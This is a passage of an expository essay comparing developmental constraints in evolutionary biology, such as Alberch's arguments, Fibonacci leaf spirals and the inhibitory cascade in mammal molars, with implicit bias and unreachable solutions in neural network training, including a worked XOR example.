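# Developmental constraints in evolution and the solutions neural network training can reach

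## How can evolving animals and trained networks be compared?

Evolutionary developmental biology (evo-devo) studies how an organism's growth from a single cell affects the evolution of its lineage. One of its main ideas is the developmental constraint, a bias in the variants a population produces, or a limit on how far they can vary, that results from how the organism develops. Many biologists now call this "developmental bias", because development can make a variant common as well as rule it out. If the idea is right, some variants are already more likely to arise than others before natural selection acts on them.

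Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, raise a similar question. Engineers choose a network's structure and fill it with random numbers. A procedure called gradient descent then determines the function the network computes by adjusting those numbers until its errors are small. Many different functions may fit the same training examples, and the network may be able to compute good functions that gradient descent never finds. Whether gradient descent has anything like a developmental constraint depends partly on how one matches the parts of a network to the parts of an animal, and people have done this in more than one way.

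### Genes, organisms and the supply of variants

An organism's genotype is its genetic information. Its phenotype is the set of its observable characteristics, from the shape of a protein to the number of its legs. The botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced both words to biology in 1911, and Pere Alberch formalised the idea of a mapping between the two in 1991, according to *Graphical processing unit accelerated enumeration and exploration of model genotype-phenotype maps* (2020), a study of protein folding. The genotype-phenotype map is the rule that turns genes into traits, and in an animal, development carries out this rule. A mutation alters the genotype, and the map and the environment together determine how the phenotype changes, if at all. Natural selection acts on the phenotype. Individuals with some traits leave more offspring than others, and those traits spread if they are heritable.

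Simple computer models illustrate the map from genotype to phenotype. One is the HP model of protein folding, which *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) reviews along with many others. Its genotype is a chain of beads, each either water-repelling (H) or polar (P), and its phenotype is the chain's lowest-energy fold on a grid. For short chains, a computer can find the fold for every genotype. Across models of this general kind, many genotypes lead to the same phenotype, and the number of genotypes per phenotype often varies by many orders of magnitude. A genotype picked at random is therefore much more likely to give some phenotypes than others, whether or not those phenotypes are useful.

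Evolution thus involves both supplying variants and sorting them. Manrubia and colleagues observe that traditional theory has worked mostly on the sorting. One argument for this focus is that a fitter phenotype outgrows its rivals exponentially, so differences in how often variants arise soon stop mattering. However, this applies only once the fitter variant has arisen. A second argument, more often assumed than stated, is that variation is isotropic, meaning that it spreads equally in every direction around the present form, so only selection can give evolution a direction. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould criticised this assumption. Manrubia and colleagues add that genotype-phenotype maps are a major source of uneven variation, though the unevenness need not point towards what would benefit the organism. They regard the wider dispute as far from settled.

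Evidence about the supply of variation is hard to get from nature, which mostly shows final outcomes. A form that no living species has may never have arisen, or it may have arisen and died out. A complete map from genotypes to forms lets biologists ask which forms could have arisen and did not, but such maps exist only for simple systems. Researchers can get this evidence more easily for neural networks, because they can train the same network from hundreds of different starting points and count how often it reaches each solution.

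### Weights, functions and gradient descent

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each takes some input numbers $x_i$, multiplies each by a weight $w_i$, adds the products and a further number $b$ (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function:

$$y = f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

The output of one unit serves as an input to others. The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections, which the designer chooses. The weights and biases, together called the parameters or loosely just "the weights", are what training changes. Initialisation is the choice of their starting values, usually small random numbers. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the desired ones. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with a small change in each weight and moves every weight a little in the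 direction that lowers it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \gamma \frac{dL}{dw}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\gamma$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the commonly used version, estimates the slope from a small sample of the examples at each step.

Once the architecture is in place, every setting of the weights gives some function from inputs to outputs. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave this rule its name. If $\Theta$ is the set of possible weight settings and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of functions that the network can express, the parameter-function map is

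$$\mathcal{M}: \Theta \to \mathcal{F}, \qquad \theta \mapsto f_\theta$$

Gradient descent moves through the parameter space $\Theta$, and the parameter-function map turns this into movement through the function space $\mathcal{F}$, which is what matters to a user. Many settings of the weights can give the same function, just as many genotypes can give the same phenotype. For instance, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function.

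Many different functions can give a network the same low training loss. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhang and others gave random labels to the images in a standard collection. Networks could memorise these labels in not much more time than they took to learn the correct ones. Such a network could also fit correctly labelled examples and give nonsense on every new image. Usually it does not, so something other than the training loss must be narrowing the choice of function.

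### Two ways to match the parts

The first comparison matches a network's weights to genes and the function the network computes to the organism. Genetic algorithms use this match directly. Midler and Vazquez (2026), writing on neuroscience, describe how these algorithms test a population of networks on a task, keep the best performers and add random noise to their weights to make the next generation. Some arguments about the future of AI use the same match, comparing evolution to gradient descent and human intelligence to whatever gradient descent might build inside a network. Pope describes an argument of this form in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* and disputes it.

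Treating weights as genes is appealing because the parameter-function map then corresponds to the genotype-phenotype map. Both map a very large space of settings to a set of outcomes, and one can ask whether some outcomes take up far more of the space than others. The comparison is weaker for mutation, which happens regardless of whether it will help, with selection acting on the results afterwards. Gradient descent computes each step from the loss, so it never produces a batch of variants to select from. It also usually updates a single network, while evolution acts on a population.

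The other comparison matches the training run to development and the trained network to the adult. The essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as broadly capable as a person) applies it to a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The human genome corresponds to the code for training and running the program, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's way of thinking and acting corresponds to what the trained program does. The engineers who wrote the code take the place of evolution.

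| In a living lineage | Weights as genes | Training as development |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | The weights | The code and written design, including the architecture |
| Development | The architecture's rule for turning weights into a function | The training run |
| Phenotype | The function the network computes | The function the trained network computes |
| Mutation | A change to the weights | A change to the code or design |
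| Selection | The loss | Researchers' decisions about which designs to keep |

Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, give the most detailed version of the developmental comparison. They count as development everything between an algorithm's description in a paper and a working model, including writing the code, compiling it and training the network. They treat the papers and code that the field publishes each year as the evolving population. Within a single network, they compare the weights to the soma, the developing body, and backpropagation (the method for computing the gradient) to somatic adaptation, in which one part of a body adjusts to changes in another. Their biological example is blood vessels, which grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen and are not individually laid out by the genome.

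Kaznatcheev and Kording use "constraint" for the requirement that parts fit together. In 2002 Kording had to write separate code for the loss and its gradient, and any mismatch was likely to ruin the model. By 2022 Kaznatcheev needed to write only the loss code, because software derived the gradient automatically. They call such a change a deconstraint, meaning a modification to development that lets one part vary without wrecking the rest, and they count backpropagation as a major one. So in their account gradient descent mostly frees designers to try new things. It could still be restrictive in another way, since a procedure that gets nearly every design to work might lead them all to a narrow range of functions. Kaznatcheev and Kording do not measure this, and they say their account is not quantitative.

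Where to look for a constraint depends on how evolution is matched to training. If weights correspond to genes, the closest counterpart to development is the parameter-function map, and gradient descent acts as both mutation and selection. If training corresponds to development, gradient descent itself might be biased. Most of the mathematics about networks suits the first comparison, while the question of whether training favours some outcomes fits more naturally into the second.

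### Machine learning and the Modern Synthesis

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, draw a broader analogy between machine learning and the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that joined Darwin's natural selection to Mendel's genetics. They argue that the Modern Synthesis treats evolution as a gradual search over a fitness landscape and leaves the internal structure of organisms out of the explanation, while machine learning treats learning as a gradual descent over an error landscape and leaves the internal structure of the network out of the design. They then match gaps in the theory with failings of the technology. For example, the theory does not explain why past adaptations should help later ones, and a network that learns a new task tends to lose the old one.

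They say they do not mean a one-to-one mapping of genes and organisms onto parts of a network, but at one point they describe gradient descent as a round of variation and selection. Random initialisation supplies a large stock of weight patterns, and training strengthens the useful ones and suppresses the others. Evolution repeats this cycle, but ordinary training cannot create new variation later without disturbing what the network has already learned.

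The analogy is suggestive, but it compares a gap in a theory with a defect in a machine. Animals have modular bodies whether or not the Modern Synthesis explains them, whereas the networks themselves can lack modular structure. Erden and Faltings offer no measurements showing that the paired failings have a common cause. Their claim that earlier learning gives little help with later tasks, unless the tasks are very similar, is also hard to reconcile with the common practice of adapting pretrained networks to new uses. To support their proposals, they outline two new learning systems and refer readers to their other papers for the experiments. One adds connections wherever different examples push a weight in opposite directions and their effects cancel out. They prove that it keeps adapting until a strict condition holds, and they suspect, but have not verified, that this condition amounts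 to reaching the best possible solution.

### Two kinds of restriction

A training bias "independent of what the loss favours" could mean two things. Suppose a network can compute two functions, $f$ and $g$, with losses $L(f)$ and $L(g)$. If $L(f) = L(g)$ but training ends at $f$ far more often, the loss cannot explain the difference, and researchers call this preference an implicit bias. If $L(g) < L(f)$ and training still ends at $f$, it has failed to reach a better solution that the network could have expressed.

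Evolution has a rough counterpart to each. Two forms may be equally fit while mutation produces one of them more often, or development may never produce a fitter form that is possible in principle. A lineage can also miss a fitter form because selection removes the intermediate forms, which are all less fit, and this has little to do with development. A network stuck where every small step raises the loss is more like this last case, so a missed solution is not by itself evidence of anything like a developmental constraint.

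Missed solutions call for a distinction between a representable function, which some setting of the weights computes, and a reachable solution, which training finds from ordinary starting weights with a reasonable probability and in a reasonable time. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. The task is XOR, or "exclusive or". The input is a pair of numbers, each $1$ or $-1$, and the network should give a positive output if the two agree and a negative one if they differ. Their smallest adequate network has four hidden units, two of which raise the output and two of which lower it:

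$$N(x) = \sigma(w_1 \cdot x) + \sigma(w_2 \cdot x) - \sigma(u_1 \cdot x) - \sigma(u_2 \cdot x)$$

The function $\sigma$, called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Setting $w_1 = (1,1)$, $w_2 = (-1,-1)$, $u_1 = (1,-1)$ and $u_2 = (-1,1)$ gives an output of $2$ when the inputs agree and $-2$ when they differ, so the network can represent XOR.

Gradient descent from small random weights nevertheless fails at least three times in four. The inputs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ point in opposite directions, so a raising unit starts out responding to exactly one of them. If both raising units respond to $(1,1)$, nothing raises the output for $(-1,-1)$. Both units output a constant zero there, so that input gives them no gradient. The other two inputs are at right angles to $(-1,-1)$, so the updates they produce don't change a unit's response to it. The two raising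 units start on different sides half the time, and so do the two lowering units, so at most one run in four has every input covered.

Adding units makes training more likely to solve XOR, even when the smaller network could already represent it. Brutzkus and Globerson prove that with more than 16 units of each type, gradient descent reaches zero loss within about thirty steps with a probability above 99 per cent, because with so many randomly initialised units, at least one almost certainly responds to each input. Erden and Faltings also use XOR to illustrate their growing network, where an added connection lets the loss fall from a point at which a small network would be stuck.

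It is unclear how far the failure generalises. With a one-in-four chance of success, someone who restarted the small network a few times might well get a solution. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) reports that a network with only two hidden units, using a smooth S-shaped function instead of the ReLU, had a loss on XOR that fell towards zero at various learning rates. So whether training reaches a solution depends on the network, its starting weights, the training procedure and the training budget. A restriction would have real consequences if the odds of success were so low that no practical number of restarts helped.

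Brutzkus and Globerson also extend the problem in a way that shows an implicit bias. The input is now a list of pairs, and the network should answer yes if any pair agrees. Many training lists contain both kinds of agreeing pair, so a small network can reach zero training loss by detecting only $(1,1)$. It then gives the wrong answer on a new list whose only agreeing pair is $(-1,-1)$, although another setting of the same weights gets every list right. In their experiments, the small network reached zero training loss but still made errors on new lists, while a network with 100 units of each sort learned the full rule.

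## What is a developmental constraint?

The small XOR network fails because of how its weights start out and change, even though correct weights exist. Biologists who write about developmental constraints similarly argue that the way an embryo develops can make a form rare or impossible, whether or not the form would be useful. The idea became prominent through a dispute in the late 1970s and 1980s over how much natural selection can explain, and the two sides often meant different things by "constraint".

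### The dispute over adaptation

Embryology had little part in the Modern Synthesis. Amundson (1994), in *Two Concepts of Constraint*, cites the embryologist Viktor Hamburger, who described the Synthesis as treating development as a "black box" that biologists could safely leave closed. Population geneticists could calculate how selection changes a population without knowing how genes build bodies. Amundson considers this a respectable way to do science. Darwin could not have written *On the Origin of Species* if he had waited for a correct account of inheritance.

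Within this framework, many biologists explained nearly every trait as an adaptation, favoured by selection because it was useful. Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked this habit, which they called adaptationism, in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). One of their examples is the fan-vaulted ceiling of King's College Chapel in Cambridge. The vaulting unavoidably leaves spaces, which contain carved bosses showing Tudor roses and portcullises. The carvings suit the Tudor chapel, but nobody would suppose that the vault exists to display them. Gould used "spandrel", an architect's word for a space left over beside an arch, for a trait that arises as a by-product of the way a body develops. Such a trait may turn out to be useful, but that does not explain its origin.

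The chapel is an example of a by-product that looks like a design, but it doesn't show how an embryo's development could rule out a form. Amundson notes that the 1979 article doesn't discuss developmental constraints in much depth. Philosophers who discussed it argued mostly about whether adaptationism is falsifiable. In Amundson's reading, Gould and Lewontin accepted that evidence can refute a particular adaptive explanation, but objected that biologists then look for another one and rarely doubt that the trait is an adaptation of some kind.

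Gould was also defending punctuated equilibrium, the view that species change little for long periods and then change quickly. Some of its supporters attributed the stable periods to developmental constraints. The evolutionary geneticists Brian Charlesworth, Russell Lande and Montgomery Slatkin replied in 1982 that constraints had "always been an integral part" of neo-Darwinian theory, and in the same paper defended selection as the main guide of evolution. Brigandt, in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, finds these claims hard to reconcile because none of their mathematical models took proper account of developmental constraints. He reports that biologists on their side mostly admitted that constraints exist but denied that they often outweigh selection.

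They had evidence for this, since breeders can change most traits by selecting on them. But Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, points out that two traits can each respond to selection while some combination of them never appears. Suppose selection favours limbs that are both very long and very thin. A population may have heritable variation in length and in width, yet limb development may be unable to produce that combination. The population would then evolve limbs that are long but not so thin, or thin but not so long. Breeding experiments on single traits can't rule out this kind of constraint.

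### Forms that nobody observes

Alberch made the clearest argument for the developmental side in a paper for a 1981 Dahlem conference on evolution and development. He imagined plotting each observed organism as a point, using two measurements, $x$ and $y$. The points fall into clusters with empty space between them. A cluster might be a species, such as the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, or a recurrent abnormality, such as its wingless mutant. Either selection has removed the forms that would fill the gaps, or development cannot produce them.

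Alberch proposed a thought experiment to distinguish between these explanations. An experimenter lets the members of one cluster breed for many generations, mating at random and without competition. The experimenter also raises the mutation rate with chemicals or radiation and records every embryo that dies. If selection had made the gaps, the descendants should gradually spread over the whole plane. If development had made them, most of the gaps should remain, and the descendants should form clusters like the original ones, plus a few small clusters of forms that could not survive in the wild.

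Alberch presented these outcomes as extremes but leaned towards the second. On that view, the internal structure of the developing organism determines which forms can arise, while selection removes the unworkable ones and determines how the others fare. He and Emily Gale later tested a more modest version of the idea on amphibian digits.

Amundson warns against reading Alberch's plot as an adaptive landscape, the familiar diagram in which peaks stand for fit combinations of genes and valleys for unfit ones. The plot has no axis for fitness. Treating the clusters as fitness peaks assumes the explanation that the experiment was supposed to test.

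In 1982, Alberch and George Oster described a sequence in which genes mutate at random, development turns the mutations into a non-random set of phenotypes, and selection then acts on that set. In this scheme, development can strongly shape which variants arise even when selection is strong.

### The 1985 definition

In *Developmental Constraints and Evolution* (1985), the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith and eight co-authors defined a developmental constraint as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes or a limitation on phenotypic variability" caused by the structure, character, composition or dynamics of the developmental system.

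In this definition, "bias" covers variants that arise unequally often, so a constraint need not make anything impossible. "Limitation" covers traits that vary only within bounds or do not vary at all. The cause must lie in development, which excludes selection among variants that development has already produced. It also excludes other sources of unevenness, such as DNA-copying errors that are more common in some parts of the genome than in others. Usefulness is not part of the definition, so a missing variant can count as constrained even if it would have been harmful.

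Maynard Smith and his co-authors also distinguished universal constraints, which follow from physics or the general properties of materials, from local constraints, which apply only to particular groups. The law of the lever imposes a universal constraint: in any animal with limbs, a change in a limb's proportions that makes it move faster reduces the force it can exert. The five-part symmetry of starfish and their relatives is a local constraint, which severely limits the body forms they can take but does not affect fish. A lineage might eventually escape a local constraint by changing how it develops, but it cannot escape a universal one this way.

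The co-authors did not doubt that developmental constraints play a significant role in evolution, but they saw little agreement about how large that role is. Amundson describes their paper as a cooperative catalogue of kinds of constraint, some of which are not developmental. He thinks it was too cooperative, because a reader could finish it with no idea why people had been arguing.

Biologists have not always kept to the 1985 definition. According to *Development and evolutionary constraints in animals* (2018), a review of why some body plans last so long, mutations that disturb highly interconnected stages of development almost always have many harmful side effects. Selection removes them, and the body plan stays the same. The review calls this a developmental constraint. The wiring of the embryo is certainly part of the explanation, but the case is doubtful under the 1985 definition because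 mutation and development do produce the variants, at least as embryos, before selection eliminates them. In Alberch's experiment, variants that died as embryos could easily be mistaken for variants that never formed, which is why he wanted a record of the dead embryos.

### Constraint on adaptation and constraint on form

Amundson traces much of the disagreement to two meanings of "constraint". People who study adaptation usually mean a constraint on adaptation, something that keeps an organism from being as well suited to its surroundings as it might be. Embryologists usually mean a constraint on form, a limit on the shapes development can produce.

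The theory of how animals look for food uses constraints on adaptation. A researcher chooses a measure, such as the average rate at which an animal gains energy, and lists the limits on what the animal can do. The researcher then calculates which behaviour does best on that measure within those limits and compares it with the real behaviour. If a bird keeps choosing a poor food source when a rich one is available, it may be unable to tell the two apart by sight. Once the model includes this limit, the bird's choice may be the best one open to it. David Stephens and John Krebs, who described the method in 1986, concluded that nobody could identify a constraint without first having a hypothesis about the best design.

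Amundson's example of a constraint on form is the arrangement of leaves on a stem. The leaves of many plants grow in a spiral, which biologists describe by a fraction. In a $3/5$ pattern, each leaf is $3/5$ of a full turn, or $216°$, from the last, so the sixth leaf sits directly above the first after three turns. The numbers in these fractions are usually neighbours in the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The head of a sunflower may have an $89/144$ pattern. Intermediate patterns are rare, both within species and between them.

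Chauncey Wright, an American mathematician and early supporter of Darwin, proposed an adaptive explanation. As the Fibonacci numbers grow, the angle between successive leaves approaches about $137.5°$. At that limit, no leaf would sit directly above another, so none would fully shade another from an overhead sun. The biologist D'Arcy Thompson objected that plants with the larger Fibonacci numbers, which come closest to this angle, are much rarer than those with small ones. He also pointed out that any of the infinitely many angles that are irrational fractions of a full turn would avoid overlaps equally well.

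Karl Niklas simulated how much light plants with different leaf patterns receive. Plants with some patterns received less light than others, even with the same number of leaves and the same leaf area. But a plant could make up the loss by changing the distance between its leaves or their tilt, and these traits respond to selection more easily than the spiral does. Niklas concluded in 1988 that the spiral is not a developmental constraint in the strict sense.

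In 1977, Graeme Mitchison had instead asked why the Fibonacci patterns occur at all. He supposed that existing leaves and the growing tip release a substance that stops new leaves from forming nearby. A new leaf forms at the first place below the tip where the concentration falls under a threshold. Mitchison showed that this rule, and many others like it, produce Fibonacci patterns, and that larger Fibonacci numbers appear when the growing tip widens a great deal. His explanation does not depend on sunlight, and it would hold whether the spiral helped the plant, harmed it or made no difference.

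Amundson finds no conflict between these results. The spiral is a constraint on form, because only certain patterns arise, but Niklas showed that it need not be a constraint on adaptation, because the plant can compensate.

The relation between the two concepts is easier to see in symbols. Let $F$ be a set of conceivable forms, $D$ the forms in it that development can produce, and $w(x)$ the fitness of form $x$ in some environment. There is a constraint on form whenever $D$ is smaller than $F$. There is a constraint on adaptation only if the best conceivable form is fitter than the best one that can develop:

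$$\max_{x \in F} w(x) > \max_{x \in D} w(x)$$

The inequality depends on the environment as well as the embryo, so finding that $D$ is smaller than $F$ does not show whether the organism is worse off. If many forms are about equally fit, as neutralists think, the absence of some may not reduce fitness. Someone who thinks that nearly every difference in form affects fitness will expect most constraints on form to reduce it. Amundson calls this view soft adaptationism. It is compatible with strong developmental constraints unless it is combined with the claim that selection has overcome them all, which he calls hard adaptationism.

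A constraint on adaptation exists only where selection would favour a form that development cannot produce, so by definition it opposes selection. A constraint on form is just a limit on which forms development can produce, and it can help selection. For example, if several parts of a body can only change together, an animal can grow larger without a separate favourable mutation for each part.

The definition Stephens and Krebs used also makes constraints look less interesting than embryologists think they are. In the 1980s Richard Dawkins listed lack of suitable variation among the reasons organisms are imperfect, along with environments that change too fast and materials that require too many resources. He accepted that development has limits but still treated it as a black box, because his argument didn't depend on why a variant was missing. Embryologists, by contrast, infer from the way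 limbs grow which digit patterns cannot form, without first showing that an animal would be better off with them.

It can also be very hard to show that a constraint on form puts animals at a disadvantage. Four-limbed vertebrates have one bone in the upper part of each limb and probably cannot develop two, so nobody can observe a population with two and compare how well it survives. By contrast, a constraint that prevented resistance to a disease that kills the young would presumably always be a disadvantage.

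If low loss in neural network training corresponds to high fitness, then training that favors some functions over others with equal loss resembles a constraint on form that does not reduce adaptation. When training never reaches a lower-loss function that the network can represent, this resembles a constraint on adaptation.

### From "constraint" to "evolvability"

During the 1990s, evolutionary developmental biologists focused less on "constraint" and more on "evolvability", roughly the capacity to produce useful heritable variation. One explanation is that constraint was used mainly to criticize adaptationism. Brigandt takes this explanation seriously, since a concept that only identifies faults in another theory explains nothing itself. Evolvability promised a positive theory of where variation comes from, and it did not require anyone to argue against selection.

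But Brigandt argues that the change was mostly rhetorical. He relies largely on reports of the 1981 conference. Participants there spoke of development as "facilitating" change and offering "opportunities", and according to one report, whenever someone mentioned a constraint, someone else would reinterpret it as an opportunity. They noted, for instance, that animal cells depend on contact with other cells to divide and move. This restricts each cell but also lets cells work together as tissues. The starfish's symmetry was a similar example, because starfish and their relatives have diversified widely within it.

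Researchers in the 1980s also thought that a lineage could change quickly after losing a constraint, and that constraints could keep the parts of a complicated organ working together as it evolved. Brigandt concludes that constraint and evolvability are two aspects of the same phenomenon, the uneven way heritable variation arises. The conference reports support him, but only for those who attended, who were unusually interested in development. Brigandt agrees that many neo-Darwinians treated constraint as a force opposed to selection.

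The word "constraint" probably encouraged biologists to see development mainly as a limit on selection. According to the conference abstract *Why are developmental constraints constraints*, they already pictured selection as a force pushing populations uphill on the adaptive landscape, and a constraint against that force was the simplest way to fit development into the picture. Wallace Arthur complained that overuse of "constraint" had made the evolutionary role of development look too negative, and he suggested "developmental drive" for its positive side. "Bias" covers both sides. Some biologists use "bias" for variants that are more or less likely and "constraint" for variants that cannot arise, but the 1985 definition of constraint includes both cases. The section *Developmental Constraints* in the sixth edition of *Developmental Biology* also applied "constraint" both to limits on possible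 phenotypes and to directions in which change is easier.

### Biased compared with what?

Salazar-Ciudad thinks that "bias" is no better a term than "constraint". In statistics, a bias is a departure from an expected value, so he asks what distribution of forms biologists expected before development altered it. He answers that they assumed isotropic variation, an equal spread in every direction, which Gould had criticised. Alberch made the same assumption in his experiment, since he expected the plane to fill evenly if development imposed no restrictions.

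Salazar-Ciudad argues that there was never any reason to expect this, because a mutation affects an animal's shape only through development. Without development there would be no shapes at all, so it makes little sense to say that development prevents shapes that would otherwise have appeared.

He supports the argument with a computer model of a flat sheet of cells. Cells along one edge release a signal that weakens with distance. Cells that receive it contract at one end and become wedge-shaped, so the sheet bends, most sharply near the edge. Mutations that alter the strength of these interactions can change only how much the sheet bends overall or how quickly the bending falls off with distance. To bend more at some distance from the edge than near it, the sheet would need a very different network of genes, which would take many mutations that change which genes affect which. Such mutations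 are rare, so a population with the original network would almost never vary in that way.

The model represents only one simple sheet of cells. Salazar-Ciudad extends the conclusion to real animals by arguing that all their shapes come from a small number of cell behaviours, such as dividing, contracting and sticking together. He thinks biologists should drop the terms "constraint" and "bias" and instead describe the variation that a given kind of development produces, which he calls its variational properties.

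The objection works better against Alberch's experiment than against the 1985 definition. Salazar-Ciudad quotes that definition as a bias "imposed on the distribution of phenotypic variation", which suggests that the distribution already existed. The original wording places the bias in the production of variants, and it does not say that variation would be even without development. It also includes limits on variability, which do not depend on what variation anyone expected. For example, there may be a certain limb that no mutation in a species ever produces.

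The word "bias" remains a problem because there is no single standard of evenness, so whether development is biased can depend on what the biologist chose to measure. Suppose that the length and width of a limb vary independently and by the same percentage. On a logarithmic plot of length against width, the limbs form a round cloud, and variation looks isotropic. If the biologist plots length against volume instead, the same limbs form a stretched, tilted cloud, because longer limbs also tend to be bulkier.

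Comparing two real developmental systems largely avoids this difficulty. If similar mutations produce a much wider range of limbs in one species than in another, measured in the same way, the difference must come from the species themselves. A biologist can then look for its cause in how their limbs develop, without assuming that either species should have varied equally in every direction.

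## How do biologists show that development limits what can evolve?

The absence of a form in nature is weak evidence of a developmental constraint, because selection may have removed it. Alberch proposed breeding animals for many generations without competition, but this is impractical for most species, so biologists have looked for other ways to distinguish constraint from selection. They have disturbed embryos, tried to breed animals with forms that development might be unable to produce, and searched for patterns shared by species with very different ways of life. More recently, one group built two gene circuits with the same output and compared how mutations affected each.

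### Disturbing embryos

If development makes some variants more likely than others, then different ways of disturbing an embryo should often produce the same few abnormalities. Alberch and Gale (1985) tested this on the toes of the axolotl, a salamander, and the African clawed frog. Both animals have five toes on each hind foot but form them in different orders. The outermost toe appears last in the axolotl, while the innermost appears last in the frog.

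Alberch and Gale treated the limb buds of young axolotls and frogs with colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing, so each bud had fewer cells from which to build a foot. The treated feet were often missing toes, usually the ones that form last. Axolotls tended to lose outer toes and frogs inner ones. Species that have lost toes during evolution show the same difference. Salamanders with four hind toes generally lack the outermost, and frogs with fewer toes have usually lost the innermost.

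The order in which toes develop explains why salamanders lose an outer toe and frogs an inner one, whereas an adaptive explanation would need a reason why each does better without that particular toe. But the experiment does not show why some species have fewer toes. Selection may have favoured smaller feet or smaller bodies, and development may only have determined which toe was lost first. A drug that slows cell division throughout a limb bud may also have different effects from the mutations that arise in wild populations.

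An experiment on mouse teeth led to a more exact prediction. Kavanagh, Evans and Jernvall found a rule for the relative sizes of molars in the house mouse, then tested it on related rodents with different diets. They reported the rule in a conference abstract, *Evolution of murine dentitions along the path of least developmental resistance*, and published the full work in 2007. A mouse has three molars on each side of its lower jaw, which form one after another from front to back. When the team removed the tooth buds from the jaw and grew them outside it, the back molars developed late, but their growth recovered if the team cut the back buds away from the front one early enough (described in Halliday and Goswami, 2013, *Testing the inhibitory cascade model in Mesozoic and Cenozoic mammaliaforms*).

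Kavanagh and her colleagues concluded that each molar inhibits the one behind it, while the surrounding tissue promotes growth. They called this the inhibitory cascade. Let $a$ be the strength of the growth-promoting influence and $i$ the strength of the inhibition. If the first molar has an area of 1, the model gives the three areas as follows, in the form used by *Variation in Molar Size and Proportions in the Hominid Lineage*:

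$$M_1 = 1, \qquad M_2 = \frac{a}{i}, \qquad M_3 = \frac{2a}{i} - 1$$

Each molar differs from the one before it by the same amount, $a/i - 1$. If promotion outweighs inhibition, the molars get larger towards the back of the jaw. If inhibition is stronger, they get smaller. In either case the second molar takes up a third of the total area:

$$\frac{M_2}{M_1 + M_2 + M_3} = \frac{a/i}{1 + a/i + (2a/i - 1)} = \frac{a/i}{3a/i} = \frac{1}{3}$$

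For example, $a/i = 0.8$ gives areas of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 for the three molars, and $a/i = 1.5$ gives 1, 1.5 and 2. In both rows, the second molar makes up a third of the total area. The third molar disappears once $a/i$ falls to one half, and below that the one-third rule no longer applies.

The prediction is restrictive because every species should lie on a single line with a slope of 2 on a graph of $M_3/M_1$ against $M_2/M_1$, although development might in principle have allowed any point on the graph. Diet could still affect where on the line a species lies. But when three numbers rise or fall in equal steps, the middle one is always a third of their total, so a species with evenly graded molars fits the rule even if inhibition did not produce them.

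Halliday and Goswami tested the model on 132 genera of living and fossil mammals, the oldest from the Middle Jurassic. In 86 genera, or 65 per cent, the second molar was intermediate in size, as the model requires. If the three sizes came in random order, this would happen a third of the time. In 39 of the 46 exceptions the second molar was the largest, and these included most of the "condylarths", a mixed group of early hoofed mammals. *The evolution of anthropoid molar proportions*, a study of 100 species of monkeys and apes, found a lower figure of 56 per cent.

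The second molar made up 34.6 per cent of total molar area on average in Halliday and Goswami's sample and 34.8 per cent in Kavanagh's. Both figures are close to a third, though significantly above it. The average would also be about a third if the three molars were similar in size on average, so the slopes that Halliday and Goswami compiled for different groups are more informative.

| Group | Slope of $M_3/M_1$ against $M_2/M_1$ | 95% confidence interval |
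|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | – |
| Old World mice and rats | 2.15 | 1.77 to 2.69 |
| Voles and lemmings | 1.39 | 1.21 to 1.56 |
| Dogs and their relatives | 0.45 | 0.38 to 0.52 |
| Mammals in general | 2.30 | 2.01 to 2.66 |

Dogs are far from the predicted slope, perhaps because their first lower molar is a specialised blade for slicing meat. Halliday and Goswami suggest that small changes in the balance of promotion and inhibition along the tooth row could explain the differences between groups. If so, the cascade could still be the mechanism, but it would be a weaker constraint, because a lineage could leave the predicted line by changing that balance.

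Vitek, Roseman and Bloch (2020) noted in *Mammal Molar Size Ratios and the Inhibitory Cascade at the Intraspecific Scale* that the model had also so far failed to explain how molars vary within a species, although it seemed to work for single developing tooth rows and for comparisons between species. This gap is awkward because a developmental constraint ought to be visible among individuals.

Benjamin Auerbach and Charles Roseman have since argued, in *The inhibitory cascade model and evolution in segmentally organized tissues*, that the model's good fit across species is mostly a statistical artefact. Researchers usually divide the areas of the second and third molars by that of the first. An unusually small first molar therefore raises both ratios, even if the sizes of the other two teeth are unrelated. If the three areas vary independently and by the same proportion, the logarithms of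 the two ratios will have a correlation of 0.5. If neighbouring teeth also resemble each other more than distant ones do, the slope rises above 1.

Auerbach and Roseman found that the model fitted body parts that do not form in sequence just as well as it fitted molars. In an example from the University of Tennessee, the upper arm and hand form before the forearm, so no cascade could run down the limb, yet the model "predicted" the sizes of the segments. This objection seriously weakens the evidence from comparisons between species. It is a weaker objection to the experiment on tooth buds, which did not depend on these ratios, although Auerbach and Roseman think the developmental evidence is weak too.

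Teeth grown outside the body may be a poor guide to which teeth could develop in a jaw, because the surrounding bone evidently affects a tooth's proportions. *Taking evo-devo to the next level*, a 2025 commentary, describes experiments in which vole molars grown outside the jaw became wider than normal, with simpler crowns than those of any known vole, living or fossil.

Hayden, Lochovska and colleagues (2020), in *Developmental variability channels mouse molar evolution*, studied the length of the upper first molar. This tooth has repeatedly become longer at the front in separate populations of house mice, including several on islands, while the lower first molar has not. The team compared embryos from two inbred laboratory strains, one with long upper molars (DUHi) and one with short ones (FVB).

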